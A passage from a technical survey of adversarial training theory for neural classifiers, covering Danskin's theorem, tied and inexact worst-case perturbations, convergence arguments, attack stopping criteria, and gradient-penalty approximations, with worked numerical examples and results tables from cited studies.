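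Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If two perturbations tie on each of 100 images, the batch has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of worst perturbations, and DDi with M = 2 averages over only two of them. The shortest vector in the hull of those two gradients need not be a descent direction for the true robust loss. Latorre and colleagues prove that a finite sample does produce the steepest descent direction under certain conditions. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023), calls the method the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training". That is a fair description of the rule, but an implementation also relies on PGD to find true maximizers.

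Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training on a synthetic problem with two weights and on CIFAR-10. On the synthetic problem, DDi gave better directions over about 50 iterations. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for up to 200 passes through the data. With DDi, robust accuracy rose faster early on and training was more stable. The abstract in the university's repository limits this gain to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, but the conference abstract omits this qualification. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch. Each image's loss then depends on the perturbations of the other images, so the maximization can no longer be done separately for each image.

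The early speed advantage is a modest result, and it does not extend to the most commonly used networks. PGD training still performs better for ReLU networks with batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues write that "current theory is unable to explain this". In a seminar talk at Warwick, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher describes an ablation that restored batch normalization, ReLU and momentum (which mixes each update with earlier ones), all of which are outside the theory.

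Raina and colleagues, including Cevher, then tried DDi on text. They trained the language model DeBERTa to tell positive from negative film reviews, running PGD on the vectors that represent the words, and attacked the trained model with TextFooler, which replaces words in the review. The division by length in step 4 made DDi appear to triple robust accuracy. With that normalization, the model's average confidence on clean reviews was 99.97%, and such overconfidence can make an attack fail, as Croce and Hein found for images. The last column of the table shows accuracy after calibration, in which the attacker divides the output scores by a suitable constant during the search.

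| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, normalized gradient | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | – |
| PGD, normalized gradient | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Normalizing the gradient in ordinary training, with no perturbations, produced most of the same apparent gain. Without normalization, confidence under DDi fell back to 97.0%. After calibration, DDi was slightly below plain PGD training under all four attacks tested, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. The better direction therefore gave no measurable improvement on these reviews. This is a reason to check any comparison in which only one method normalizes its gradients, though the experiment doesn't test the CIFAR-10 result.

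### How often ties matter

One defence of single-maximizer training is that ties are rare. Rademacher's theorem implies that φ has a gradient at almost every θ. Where φ is differentiable, all maximizers share one gradient and the corollary is true, so the corollary almost surely holds for weights drawn at random.

Ties are rare among randomly drawn weights, but minimizing a maximum tends to lead towards them, because the optimizer lowers whichever loss is largest until another overtakes it. In the two-weight example, suppose training starts at θ = (0, 1), where g₁ = 2 and g₂ = −1. Steps against ∇g₁ reduce θ₂ until it reaches zero, where the two losses tie. From then on the weights stay near the line θ₂ = 0, even though it has zero area in the plane.

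A point near a tie is almost as bad as one on it, because steps have finite length. At θ = (0, 0.01), φ equals 0.02 and is differentiable, since only g₁ attains the maximum. The step −t∇g₁ lowers φ until t = 0.005. After that g₂ is the larger loss, and any t above 0.03 leaves φ higher than it started.

There is some evidence that real networks often have several perturbations that are almost equally bad. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The local maxima they found were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their losses were concentrated in a narrow range with no outliers. Cevher reports the same pattern in the Warwick talk and concludes that optimized perturbations are "typically not unique". However, local maxima with nearly equal losses may not be tied global maxima. The damage also depends on the angles between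 the weight gradients at those perturbations, which these experiments didn't measure, and two very different perturbations could have similar weight gradients.

Averaging over a batch dilutes the effect. Let pₖ be the gradient that the attack selects for image k, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients over K images. Applying Danskin's formula to each image gives the rate of change of the average robust loss along −ḡ:

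−‖ḡ‖² + (1/K) Σₖ max over tied gradients p of image k of (pₖ − p)·ḡ

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, and the term for an image without a tie is zero. The step raises the average loss only if the disagreement among tied gradients, averaged over the whole batch, exceeds ‖ḡ‖². A few ties among hundreds of images will seldom do that early in training, but ties can matter more as training approaches a minimum. If ḡ shrinks to a tenth of its length, ‖ḡ‖² shrinks a hundredfold, while the disagreement shrinks only about tenfold.

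### Convergence without descent at every step

A stronger defence accepts that some steps go up. Optimization theory has long known that subgradient methods can reach a minimum without lowering the function at every step, and the two-weight example shows how. Start at the origin, take steps of 0.1 times the gradient at one maximizer, and pick g₁ whenever there is a tie. The values of φ are

0, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, …

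The first step raises φ, as shown in the counterexample. The next two steps use g₂, which is now the larger loss, and together they lower φ by more than the first step raised it. Every three steps lower φ by 0.3, exactly as much as three steps of the same size along the shortest-vector direction (−1, 0). In this example, ignoring the tie doesn't slow ordinary training on average, and ordinary training needs only one maximizer per step.

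For convex losses this generalizes. Let v be a subgradient of φ at θ, and let θ̂ be any point where φ is lower. After a step of size η, the squared distance to θ̂ satisfies

‖θ − ηv − θ̂‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ̂)) + η²‖v‖²

For small enough η, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the weights move closer to θ̂ even if φ goes up. In the example, the first step raises φ by 0.1 but cuts the squared distance to the better point (−1, 0) from 1 to 0.85. If φ has a minimum and the subgradients stay bounded, step sizes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on bring the best value found arbitrarily close to that minimum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses the convex version of the theorem and therefore does not guarantee descent.

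Deep networks are not convex in their weights, so this proof does not cover them. A weaker version survives if the loss is smooth. Suppose that the curvature of g in the weights never exceeds a constant ρ in magnitude. Then for any maximizer δ* at θ,

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ*) ≥ φ(θ) + ∇θg(θ, δ*)·(θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

This is the subgradient inequality with an error that is small for nearby weights. Subgradient methods also have convergence guarantees for such functions, but only to points that are close to stationary, which may be far from a minimum. Katende's result on the same obstacle implies that ReLU networks have no such constant ρ. All of these arguments also assume an exact maximizer. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends Danskin's theorem to losses with kinks, but getting a subgradient still requires one optimal perturbation, and a suboptimal one may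 give a useless direction.

The steps must also be small. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other's last move. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust. The same happens with the function |x| when x must stay between −1 and 1. The best response to δ = 1 is x = −1, the best response to that is δ = −1, then x = 1, and so on, so φ stays at its maximum. With small, shrinking gradient steps, x converges to zero. The result is therefore more a concern for training that fits the model fully to each batch of attacks than for the usual loop of one attack and one small update.

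In his lecture, Cevher says of his own group's finding that "the lack of descent does not seem to matter" in practice. The falling loss curves that Mądry and colleagues published are consistent with this, but they cannot show whether each step reduced φ, because they plot a long-run trend in the loss that PGD found, which is only a lower bound on φ. Occasional increases would not be unusual either. Even without an adversary, stochastic gradient descent regularly raises the full training loss for a step, because each batch is only a sample of the data.

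## How good the attack must be

PGD rarely returns an exact maximizer, so adversarial training usually computes the weight gradient at a perturbation less harmful than the worst one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no fast algorithm can always find it unless P = NP.

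A perturbation δ̂ is an η-maximizer if its loss is within η of the maximum, meaning g(θ, δ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − η. The optimizer's step size is now written s. The harm from a given η depends mainly on the shape of the loss as a function of the perturbation.

### A gradient error bound under strong concavity

Suppose that S is convex and that g is μ-strongly concave in δ. This means that for any two perturbations

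g(θ, δ) ≤ g(θ, δ′) + ∇δg(θ, δ′)·(δ − δ′) − (μ/2)‖δ − δ′‖²

so the loss bends away below each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ. Suppose also that the weight gradient is K-Lipschitz in δ, so that moving δ by a distance r changes ∇θg by at most Kr. The error in the gradient then follows in four steps:

1. A strongly concave function has only one maximizer δ*, so Danskin's theorem gives ∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*).
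2. No direction that stays inside S raises the loss from δ*, so with δ′ = δ* the middle term is zero or negative. Hence g(θ, δ̂) ≤ φ(θ) − (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖².
3. The gap is at most η, so ‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2η/μ).
4. By the Lipschitz condition, ‖∇θg(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ K√(2η/μ).

The bound is tight for the earlier example g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, where μ = K = 1. At θ = 0.5 the maximizer is δ = 0.5. An attack that stops at 0.4 leaves a gap of 0.005 and a gradient error of 0.1, which is exactly √(2 × 0.005). Because of the square root, reducing the gradient error tenfold requires reducing the gap a hundredfold.

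A step against the approximate gradient still lowers φ as long as the error has a smaller norm than ∇φ(θ). The bound guarantees this when η < μ‖∇φ(θ)‖²/(2K²). This limit on η shrinks as training approaches a stationary point, so a crude attack may be good enough early in training but too weak later.

Unfortunately, strong concavity fails for the usual image classifiers, since the cross-entropy of a ReLU network is convex in δ within each linear region.

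### Penalizing the perturbation instead of bounding it

Sinha and colleagues obtain strong concavity by changing the inner problem. They remove the ball and charge the attacker for the size of the perturbation. With a squared ℓ2 penalty, the new worst-case loss is

φ_γ(θ) = max over δ of [L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²]

If the input gradient is β-Lipschitz, the loss has curvature at most β in any direction, and subtracting the penalty lowers that curvature by γ. When γ > β, the penalized loss is therefore strongly concave in the input with μ = γ − β, and gradient ascent cuts the distance to the maximizer by a constant factor per step. The maximizer is unique, so φ_γ is differentiable everywhere if the loss is also smooth in the weights.

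The penalized problem also gives an upper bound on the original worst-case loss. For any perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, the loss is at most φ_γ(θ) + γε²/2. In the logistic example with θ = 2 and x = 1, where β = 1, choosing γ = 2 gives a penalized maximizer of δ = −0.156 and φ_γ = 0.145. For ε = 0.25 the bound is 0.208, compared with the true robust loss of 0.201.

In exchange, the trainer gives up direct control over the perturbation budget. The trainer chooses only the weight of the penalty, and the resulting perturbations are larger for some images than for others. A large weight makes the inner problem easy but protects only against small perturbations.

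Their convergence theorem allows η-maximizers. For losses that are smooth but not convex in the weights, the average squared gradient of the penalized objective falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, down to a floor proportional to K²η/μ, so the attack's error does not accumulate. The proof bounds the squared gradient error by K²η/μ, which is too small by a factor of two. In the quadratic example above, this bound is 0.005, but the true squared error is 0.01. The conclusion still holds with the larger constant.

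Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a network of smooth activation functions. At their main setting, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to defend against larger perturbations, the problem was not concave for more than 10% of the images. The method matched or beat PGD training against small perturbations and did worse against large ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover the most common benchmark setting, ℓ∞ perturbations, because an ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest coordinate of δ and so adds no curvature in the others.

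### What survives without concavity

Without concavity, no bound on the gradient error can depend on η alone. Let two perturbations have losses θ + 0.01 and −θ, so that

φ(θ) = max(θ + 0.01, −θ)

At θ = 0 the first perturbation is the only maximizer, and φ has gradient +1. The second perturbation's loss is only 0.01 lower, but its gradient is −1. An attack that returns the second perturbation makes the optimizer increase θ, which raises φ. Replacing 0.01 with any smaller positive number leaves both gradients unchanged. This reversal happens even though φ is differentiable at θ = 0, unlike at the exact ties in the previous section.

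The example is less alarming than it looks, because both losses are convex in θ. For any such loss, let v = ∇θg(θ, δ̂) at an η-maximizer. Then

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v·(θ′ − θ) ≥ φ(θ) − η + v·(θ′ − θ)

A vector that satisfies this inequality for every θ′ is called an η-subgradient. If some θ′ has a robust loss more than η below φ(θ), a small enough step against v moves the weights closer to θ′. Such a step can therefore lead away from the minimizer only when φ(θ) is within η of the minimum. In the example, φ(0) = 0.01 and the minimum is 0.005, at θ = −0.005.

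The same inequality bounds the effect of an inexact attack over a whole run. Let R be the starting distance to a minimizer and G a bound on the length of the gradients. After N steps of size R/(G√N), the average of the weights over those steps has a robust loss within RG/√N + η of the minimum. The first term is the classical guarantee for the method with exact subgradients, and the inexact attack adds only η to it.

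Arbitrary gradient errors can do more harm than errors from a weak attack, because the gradient at an η-maximizer belongs to a loss that never exceeds φ. In *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, Gösgens and Van Parys (2025) let an adversary add any vectors to the subgradients, subject to a limit on their total squared length. For the classical method, the worst-case gap to the minimum loss grows at least with the square of the total error. Gösgens and Van Parys derive step sizes, smaller in the early iterations, for which the gap grows only linearly, so an error of length e at every step adds at most Re to the final gap.

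### Weakly convex losses and cycles

When g is smooth but not convex in the weights, the η-subgradient inequality needs the extra term −(ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² from the previous section, where ρ bounds the curvature. With η = 0, the resulting inequality defines a weakly convex function.

Such functions can have kinks, where the length of a subgradient is a poor measure of progress. For |θ| it equals one at every point except the minimum. The usual substitute is the gradient of a smoothed function called the Moreau envelope:

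M(θ) = min over θ′ of [φ(θ′) + ρ‖θ′ − θ‖²]

If ∇M(θ) has length τ, then θ is within τ/(2ρ) of a point where φ has a subgradient no longer than τ.

To see the effect of an inexact attack, let θ̂ be the minimizer in the definition of M(θ). Weak convexity gives φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) ≥ (3ρ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Combining this with the η-subgradient inequality gives

v·(θ − θ̂) ≥ ρ‖θ − θ̂‖² − η = ‖∇M(θ)‖²/(4ρ) − η

A small enough step against v therefore lowers M whenever ‖∇M(θ)‖² > 4ρη, so training can keep making progress until the gradient of the envelope has length about 2√(ρη). This argument does not assume concavity in δ. However, η is the distance from the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network.

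If η is large, training may go in circles. Suppose θ has two weights, g(θ, δ) = θ·δ, and δ can be any vector of length at most one, so φ(θ) = ‖θ‖. If the attack always returns a unit vector at a right angle to θ, rotated in the same direction each time, every update lowers the loss at the perturbation it used. But with small steps the weights move around the origin, and φ never falls.

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, rule out such cycles by changing the objective. They minimize the loss at the output A(θ) of the attack algorithm that training actually runs, or at the best output of several algorithms. Since A(θ) is not a maximizer, the indirect effect no longer cancels, and the gradient becomes

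∇θg(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ)·∇δg(θ, A(θ))

where DA(θ) holds the derivatives of the attack's output with respect to the weights. Training has to differentiate through the attack, which Danskin's theorem otherwise makes unnecessary. If the loss and the attack are smooth, stochastic subgradient steps reach a point where the envelope's gradient has length τ after a number of steps proportional to 1/τ⁴. The envelope falls almost monotonically in expectation, so there are no limit cycles.

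Gradient ascent with several steps is smooth enough for this theorem, but ℓ∞ PGD is not, because its sign steps make the output jump when a coordinate of the input gradient changes sign. The theorem also concerns only the loss under the chosen algorithms, so a stronger attack may still find a much higher loss.

Even with exact attacks, training can cycle across batches. Suppose that two batches have worst-case losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, and that training alternates between them with step size 0.5. The weight ends up alternating between 1/3 and −1/3, although the average loss is smallest at zero. Combining the two batches removes the cycle, as does shrinking the step size over time. Such cycles also occur in ordinary training, so they are a reason to choose step sizes and batches carefully rather than an objection to approximate attacks.

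### A stopping criterion for the attack

Although η is unknown, one can measure how much the attack could still gain to first order. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, call their measure the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

c(δ̂) = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̂)·∇δg(θ, δ̂)

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, this has a closed form:

c(δ̂) = ε‖∇δg(θ, δ̂)‖₁ − δ̂·∇δg(θ, δ̂)

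Let ε = 0.1, and suppose the input gradient at δ̂ = (0.1, −0.05) is (3, −4). The first term is 0.7 and the second is 0.5, so c = 0.2. To first order, this is how much the loss would increase if the second coordinate moved to −0.1. c is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every coordinate with a nonzero derivative is already at the edge of the ball in the direction that raises the loss.

If the loss is concave in δ, the gap η is at most c. If it is μ-strongly concave, the gradient error is at most K√(c/μ). Wang and colleagues use this bound to prove convergence, but they assume strong concavity throughout the ball, an assumption that commonly used ReLU networks do not satisfy.

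Without concavity, c = 0 doesn't imply that the attack has found a maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with a single ReLU unit, where the loss is max(θδ, 0)² for δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the weight gradient is 2. At δ = 0, the input gradient is zero, so c = 0, but the weight gradient is also zero and training stops. Overconfident output scores can also make the input gradient vanish, which brings c near zero even if the attack has failed.

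The criterion was still informative in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by their value of c. Across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as c decreased. They also trained networks with 20-step attacks, using a different step size for each network. The most robust networks used steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and their values of c were concentrated closer to zero, although the loss distributions were almost the same. With the step size fixed at ε/6, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference.

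Attack quality mattered most late in training. PGD easily reached low values of c at epoch 10 of 120, but this was harder by epoch 60. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust than using PGD throughout. It also raised the share of attacked images with c below 0.1 late in training, from under 30% to above 35%. The FGSM phase has to be limited because training on FGSM alone can collapse.

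They turned this into a schedule called dynamic training. The attack on each image stops once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero by epoch 100. The table compares its results on a wide residual network with those of Mądry and colleagues and those of a curriculum that gradually adds PGD steps. The last column gives results against a 30-step attack whose loss is based on the difference between output scores.

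| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Score-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

Dynamic training gains 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 under the score-difference attack. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the improvement in true robustness may be smaller than the 2.9 points measured under PGD. The late-stage result fits the tolerance derived above, which requires the attack to improve as ∇φ shrinks, but the tolerance doesn't explain why a strong attack early on would do harm. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples inhibit the learning of features or push the network towards overly complex ones.

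### Local maxima and the restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues give a different argument for using local maxima. A local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set S′, so one can apply Danskin's theorem to S′. The gradient then gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over S′.

This is correct if the local maximum is the only maximizer in S′, but it implies little about φ. In the example with losses θ + 0.01 and −θ, if S′ contains only the second perturbation, the step lowers the maximum over S′ but raises the maximum over S. The set S′ also changes with every attack, so successive steps may lower different functions. The defence shows only that an update helps against the perturbation just found. A stronger conclusion about φ requires evidence that local maxima are nearly as high as the global one.

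Their main evidence is the restart experiment from the previous section, in which 100,000 runs of PGD per image reached maxima that were far apart but had similar losses. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two maxima, which is direct evidence that it is not concave, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

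The experiment cannot rule out a rare, much higher maximum, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If PGD reaches such a maximum from a fraction p of starting points, 100,000 independent restarts miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000. This probability is about 5% for p = 0.00003, so the experiment excludes only maxima that PGD reaches more often than that. A maximum could easily be rarer in high dimensions, where even a wide region can fill a tiny share of the ball. For example, a box half as wide as the ball in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates fills only 2^−3072 of the ball's volume.

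Restarts also matter in the MNIST results of "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks". The adversarially trained network's accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. The single 40-step run therefore missed errors on about 4% of the test images.

Similar losses also don't imply similar weight gradients. The experiment suggests that η is small, which the η-subgradient and weakly convex results require. It doesn't support a bound on the gradient error, which would need the perturbations to be close together.

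### A high loss is not always an error

Cevher, Robey, Latorre and others object to the attack's goal of maximizing the cross-entropy, not to how accurately it does so. Even a perturbation that exactly maximizes the cross-entropy may leave the classification correct when another perturbation in the ball would change it.

Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation gives it probability 0.11, with 0.09 for the second class and 0.10 for each of the others. The cross-entropy is 2.21, yet the classification is still correct. Another perturbation gives probability 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to the second. This is an error, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first perturbation.

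The paper also works through a full example with a linear classifier. The three output scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the input is (0, −1), and the first class is correct. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8, the cross-entropy is largest at δ = (0, 0.8), where it is 0.97. The scores there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier still picks the correct class. At δ = (0.57, 0.57), the loss is lower, at 0.92, but the scores are about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier picks the third class.

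The problem arises only with three or more classes. With two, the cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the scores, so maximizing it finds an error if one exists. With any number of classes, if φ(θ) is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no error is possible. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) always means an error, so the problem arises between these two values.

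The proposed remedy, BETA, runs one attack for each wrong class. Each attack maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score, and BETA keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the maximization is exact, BETA finds an error whenever one exists. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy and ran about five times faster. A targeted version of PGD that is already part of AutoAttack came just as close, so most of BETA's benefit for evaluation was already available.

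The gains are smaller for training. In a comparison on ResNet-18, ten-step PGD training reached 44.4% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, and ten-step BETA training reached 44.3%. By the last checkpoint, PGD training had fallen to 42.6%, while BETA training was still at 44.1%. BETA avoided most of a late decline known as robust overfitting, but each update took considerably more computation. Danskin's theorem also doesn't justify BETA's outer step, which lowers the cross-entropy at a perturbation that maximizes a different objective, so the indirect effect need not be zero.

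### Checking an attack in practice

A practitioner can test a training attack by saving a model and attacking the same images more thoroughly. The highest loss found, minus the loss from the training attack, is a lower bound on η. An upper bound would require a verification program.

The simplest change is to run more steps, with a smaller step size, until the loss stops rising. A fixed number of steps is a poor stopping rule. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* recorded the iteration at which two of AutoAttack's methods found their best result on each of 88 CIFAR-10 images. That iteration varied widely between images. The default limits mostly stopped the search too early, and even a limit of 500 iterations was sometimes too low.

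The next step is to restart the attack and keep the most harmful result for each image. Computing c at the end of each run takes one more input gradient and shows whether the run had converged. But c is also near zero when the input gradient has vanished, so it should always be read together with the size of that gradient.

Repeated runs of PGD can all miss the same perturbations, so a second solver is worth the extra time. It can be PGD on the difference between scores, a gradient-free search, or a general-purpose solver for constrained optimization. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* adapts PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver that stops when estimates of stationarity and constraint violation fall below set tolerances. Different solvers and losses found different patterns of perturbation, some spread over many pixels and others concentrated on a few.

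The most direct check for training is to compute the weight gradient of the average loss over a batch twice, once at the perturbations from the training attack and once at the strongest perturbations found. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small descent step using the first gradient also lowers the loss at the stronger perturbations. If it is negative, the step raises that loss, and the training attack needs more iterations or restarts.

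## Replacing the attack by a gradient penalty

When the budget ε is small, the gradient at the clean input is enough to estimate the worst-case loss, so a gradient penalty can replace the attack.

### The first-order expansion

Suppose that the input gradient is β-Lipschitz, with the input measured in the norm that defines the ball and the gradient in the dual norm ‖·‖*. The expansion then takes three steps:

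1. On the way from x to x + δ, the slope of the loss drifts away from its starting value by at most β‖δ‖² times the fraction of the path covered. Adding up the drift gives |L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − ∇ₓL·δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖².
2. By the definition of the dual norm, ∇ₓL·δ ≤ ε‖∇ₓL‖* for every δ in the ball. Hence φ(θ) ≤ L + ε‖∇ₓL‖* + βε²/2.
3. Let u be a vector of norm one for which ∇ₓL·u = ‖∇ₓL‖*. The perturbation εu is in the ball, so φ(θ) ≥ L(θ, x + εu, y) ≥ L + ε‖∇ₓL‖* − βε²/2.

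Together, the two bounds give

φ(θ) = L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖* + O(ε²)

The middle term is the gradient penalty, and the error is at most βε²/2, so it depends on the curvature of the loss. The same bounds show that the one-step perturbation εu is an η-maximizer with η = βε².

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) states the expansion as a lemma and applies it to each step of an iterative attack. A step of length α raises the loss by about α times the dual norm of the gradient at the current point. If the gradient never changed, ten steps of length ε/10 would raise the loss by exactly the penalty, so PGD can raise it by more only if the gradient changes along the way.

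### The best perturbation in three norms

The table gives the perturbation εu for each ball, with the input gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.1 as an example.

| Ball | Best perturbation | In the example | Penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(∇ₓL), which is FGSM | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ | 0.045 |
| ℓ2 | ε∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂ | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ | 0.032 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the coordinate with the largest derivative in magnitude, with that derivative's sign | (0.1, 0, 0) | ε‖∇ₓL‖∞ | 0.030 |

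Limits on pixel values can lower these figures. If the second pixel is already at 0, the attack cannot lower it, and the best ℓ∞ perturbation gains 0.035 instead of 0.045. The plain formula therefore overstates the attack's gain on images with many fully black or white pixels, such as the digits in MNIST.

For the logistic example with θ = 2, x = 1 and ε = 0.25, the input gradient is −0.2384 and the penalty is 0.0596. Adding the penalty to the clean loss of 0.1269 gives an estimate of 0.1865, compared with the true robust loss of 0.2014. The estimate is too low because this loss is convex in x and therefore lies above its tangent.

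Two papers from 2015 built training methods on this linearization. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linearized problem for every ℓp ball and wrote the training objective as the clean loss plus the dual-norm penalty. For p between 1 and infinity, coordinate j of the best perturbation is

δⱼ = ε · sign(∂ⱼL) · (|∂ⱼL|/‖∇ₓL‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

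where ∂ⱼL is the derivative with respect to coordinate j and 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p grows, the exponent shrinks to zero and every coordinate moves by the full ε, as in FGSM. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the largest coordinate still moves. The rule they print for ℓ1 omits the absolute value and the sign. For the gradient (0.1, −0.3) it would pick the first coordinate and gain only a third of the possible increase.

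Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, started from robust optimization and reached the same linearized problem. Their algorithm takes one step on the input to increase the loss, then one step on the weights to decrease it, which roughly doubles the training time. They collected 1,203 adversarial digits that fooled an ordinary MNIST network and retrained it separately with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. The retrained networks classified 80.0%, 76.6% and 33.8% of these digits correctly, respectively. These figures are not robust accuracies, because the digits targeted the original network rather than the retrained ones.

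Both groups trained on perturbed inputs and used the penalty to explain why that works. Training on the penalty itself requires its gradient with respect to the weights, and *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) soon offered a backpropagation algorithm for computing it.

### The weight gradient of the penalty

The linearized worst-case loss is itself a maximum:

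ψ(θ) = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of [L(θ, x, y) + ε u·∇ₓL(θ, x, y)]

If L has continuous second derivatives, Danskin's theorem applies to ψ with the direction u in the role of the perturbation. When a single direction u* attains the maximum, it can be treated as a constant, and

∇ψ(θ) = ∇θL + ε(∇θ∇ₓL)u*

Here ∇θ∇ₓL is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. It measures how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is therefore ε times this matrix applied to the maximizing direction.

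The maximizing direction is unique for an ℓ2 ball if the input gradient is not zero. For uniqueness on an ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate of the gradient must be nonzero, and on an ℓ1 ball, one coordinate must be strictly the largest in magnitude. Where these conditions fail, the penalty may have a kink, and the formula for tied maximizers applies.

Adversarial training instead computes the ordinary weight gradient at the attacked input. Expanding that gradient around x gives

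∇θL(θ, x + εu*, y) = ∇θL + ε(∇θ∇ₓL)u* + O(ε²)

if the mixed derivatives are themselves Lipschitz in x. The first two terms are exactly ∇ψ(θ), so a small adversarial step and a penalty step agree to first order in ε. A stronger attack doesn't change this conclusion when u* is unique. For the ℓ∞ ball, if ε is so small that no coordinate of the input gradient changes sign inside the ball, the FGSM corner is the exact maximizer. For the ℓ2 ball, the exact maximizer points along the gradient at the attacked input, which differs from the gradient at x by at most βε, so it lies within order ε² of εu*.

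In the logistic example, the mixed derivative is 0.0908 and u* = −1, so the penalty contributes −0.0227 to the weight gradient at ε = 0.25. The table compares the two methods at three budgets.

| ε | Robust loss | Clean loss plus penalty | Weight gradient, attacked input | Weight gradient, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2014 | 0.1865 | −0.1368 | −0.1419 |
| 0.125 | 0.1602 | 0.1567 | −0.1295 | −0.1306 |
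| 0.025 | 0.1330 | 0.1329 | −0.1214 | −0.1215 |

When ε is ten times smaller, the error in the loss is about a hundred times smaller.

The penalty's gradient is negative, so gradient descent on the penalty makes the weight larger. The penalty is εθ/(1 + exp(θ)), which falls once θ exceeds about 1.28, because the model's growing confidence flattens the loss faster than the larger weight steepens it. A network can therefore lower a gradient penalty by becoming more confident on examples it already gets right, as well as by becoming less sensitive to its input.

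### When the penalty vanishes but the attack does not

Squared error shows what can go wrong even in a linear model. Let the residual r be the prediction wᵀx minus the target, with loss r²/2. An ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, so the worst-case loss is

½(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ½ε²‖w‖₁²

The first two terms are the clean loss and the gradient penalty. If the model fits an example exactly, r = 0 and the penalty is zero, but the last term remains.

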